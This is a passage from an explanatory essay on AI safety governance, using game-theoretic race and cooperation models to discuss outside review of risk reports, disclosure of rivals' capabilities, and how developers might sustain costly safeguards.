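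Anthropic's policy now requires a full outside review whenever a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They must say whether they agree with the reasons for the redactions and whether the missing material bears on any disagreement. They may publish anything except confidential information, which is better than the veto Anthropic held over the October review. Outside review is mostly optional for other reports, and GovAI notes that the reports still depend largely on what the company says about itself.

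With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation in the reputation model requires only a one-in-three chance, q, of knowing a player's record, so even patchy evidence might be enough. But q is the same for everyone in the model, whereas real developers have a large say in what outsiders see, and careless ones have the most to hide. If careful developers all accept outside review, refusing may start to look suspicious, although a company could also refuse in order to protect its research.

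### Can knowing about rivals make a race more dangerous?

Information about rivals' abilities can have a very different effect from information about their conduct. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and found that information about abilities could make disaster more likely.

Each team in the model has a random level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Suppose there are two teams, ability ranges from 0 to 1, and each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If both abilities are public, the stronger team chooses a safety level equal to its lead in ability. With a lead of 0.2, its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If it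 chose a higher level, its rival could win by taking no precautions.

The model's equations give the following average chances of avoiding disaster in a two-team race.

| What each team knows | Ability from 0 to 1, a rival's victory as bad as disaster | Ability from 0 to 2, a rival's victory as bad as disaster | Ability from 0 to 1, a rival's safe victory worth half as much as one's own |
|---|---|---|---|
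| Nobody's ability | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Both teams' | 33% | 58% | 58% |

(The last figure is for the safest of several possible outcomes.)

Complete ignorance is safest in every column, but AI developers already know a good deal about their own models. For them, the effect of disclosure is the difference between the last two rows. With these numbers, learning about the rival makes no difference on average in one case, does harm in another, and can help in the third. The case against disclosing capabilities is therefore weaker than the comparison with complete ignorance suggests.

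Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later examined a wider range of technology races and also found that information could help or harm safety. Developers have less reason to compromise on safety when they learn that a rival is far ahead or far behind, and more reason when they learn that it is close.

OpenAI made a disclosure of this kind when it announced Astra's possible hacking ability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was sharing this to be transparent with the public and with safety and security specialists. But rivals also learned from the announcement how advanced OpenAI's next model was. According to the prisoner's dilemma models, a developer with a similar AI model would be the most likely to respond by cutting corners.

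A company can't easily publish evidence about its safeguards without revealing what they guard against. A reviewer could reduce this problem by describing the company's conduct in detail and its capabilities only roughly. Neither model shows how well this would work. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety levels only once, so they can't reward a careful rival or respond to a careless one.

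### Which spatial predictions survive?

Distance matters little to the spread of safety techniques when developers publish them. In the migration model, cooperation failed to spread when it had to pass through each group in turn, but a published safeguard can reach every developer on the same day. Different rules and rewards at home explain the lack of published frameworks among the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments better than isolation does, because those companies could read the American frameworks.

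Developers still need a reward for keeping a safeguard that is expensive to run and mainly benefits others. A developer can copy OpenAI's monitoring system from a web page and switch it off a month later to save computing power. Disclosure may repeatedly bring the practice back, as migration does in the model, but it doesn't stop competition from pushing developers to drop it again.

Disclosure makes clustering even less promising. Ohtsuki and colleagues derived a rule for cases where players compete with one group and copy another. Under this rule, if each developer competes with four companies and copies only those four, cooperation is favored when its benefit-to-cost ratio is above 4. If each developer reads and copies 20 companies, including the same four, the ratio must be above 20. Reading everyone's publications spreads good techniques, but it also breaks up the clusters that protect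 cooperators in the spatial models.

The models predict that cooperation is impossible when a few developers all compete with one another. This is the prediction that evidence of conduct could overturn, because it assumes that players can't respond to what a particular rival has done. With b = 3 and c = 1, two developers who can see each other's conduct and expect to meet again could sustain cooperation without any cluster.

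Reciprocity is harder with five developers, because a safeguard that protects everyone also protects a company that refused to adopt one, and the others can't withdraw it from that company alone. But they can withhold other benefits, such as joint testing, early warnings about new threats, or help with safety research. Developers that want to reward one another's care would do better to exchange these benefits than to threaten to relax their own safeguards.
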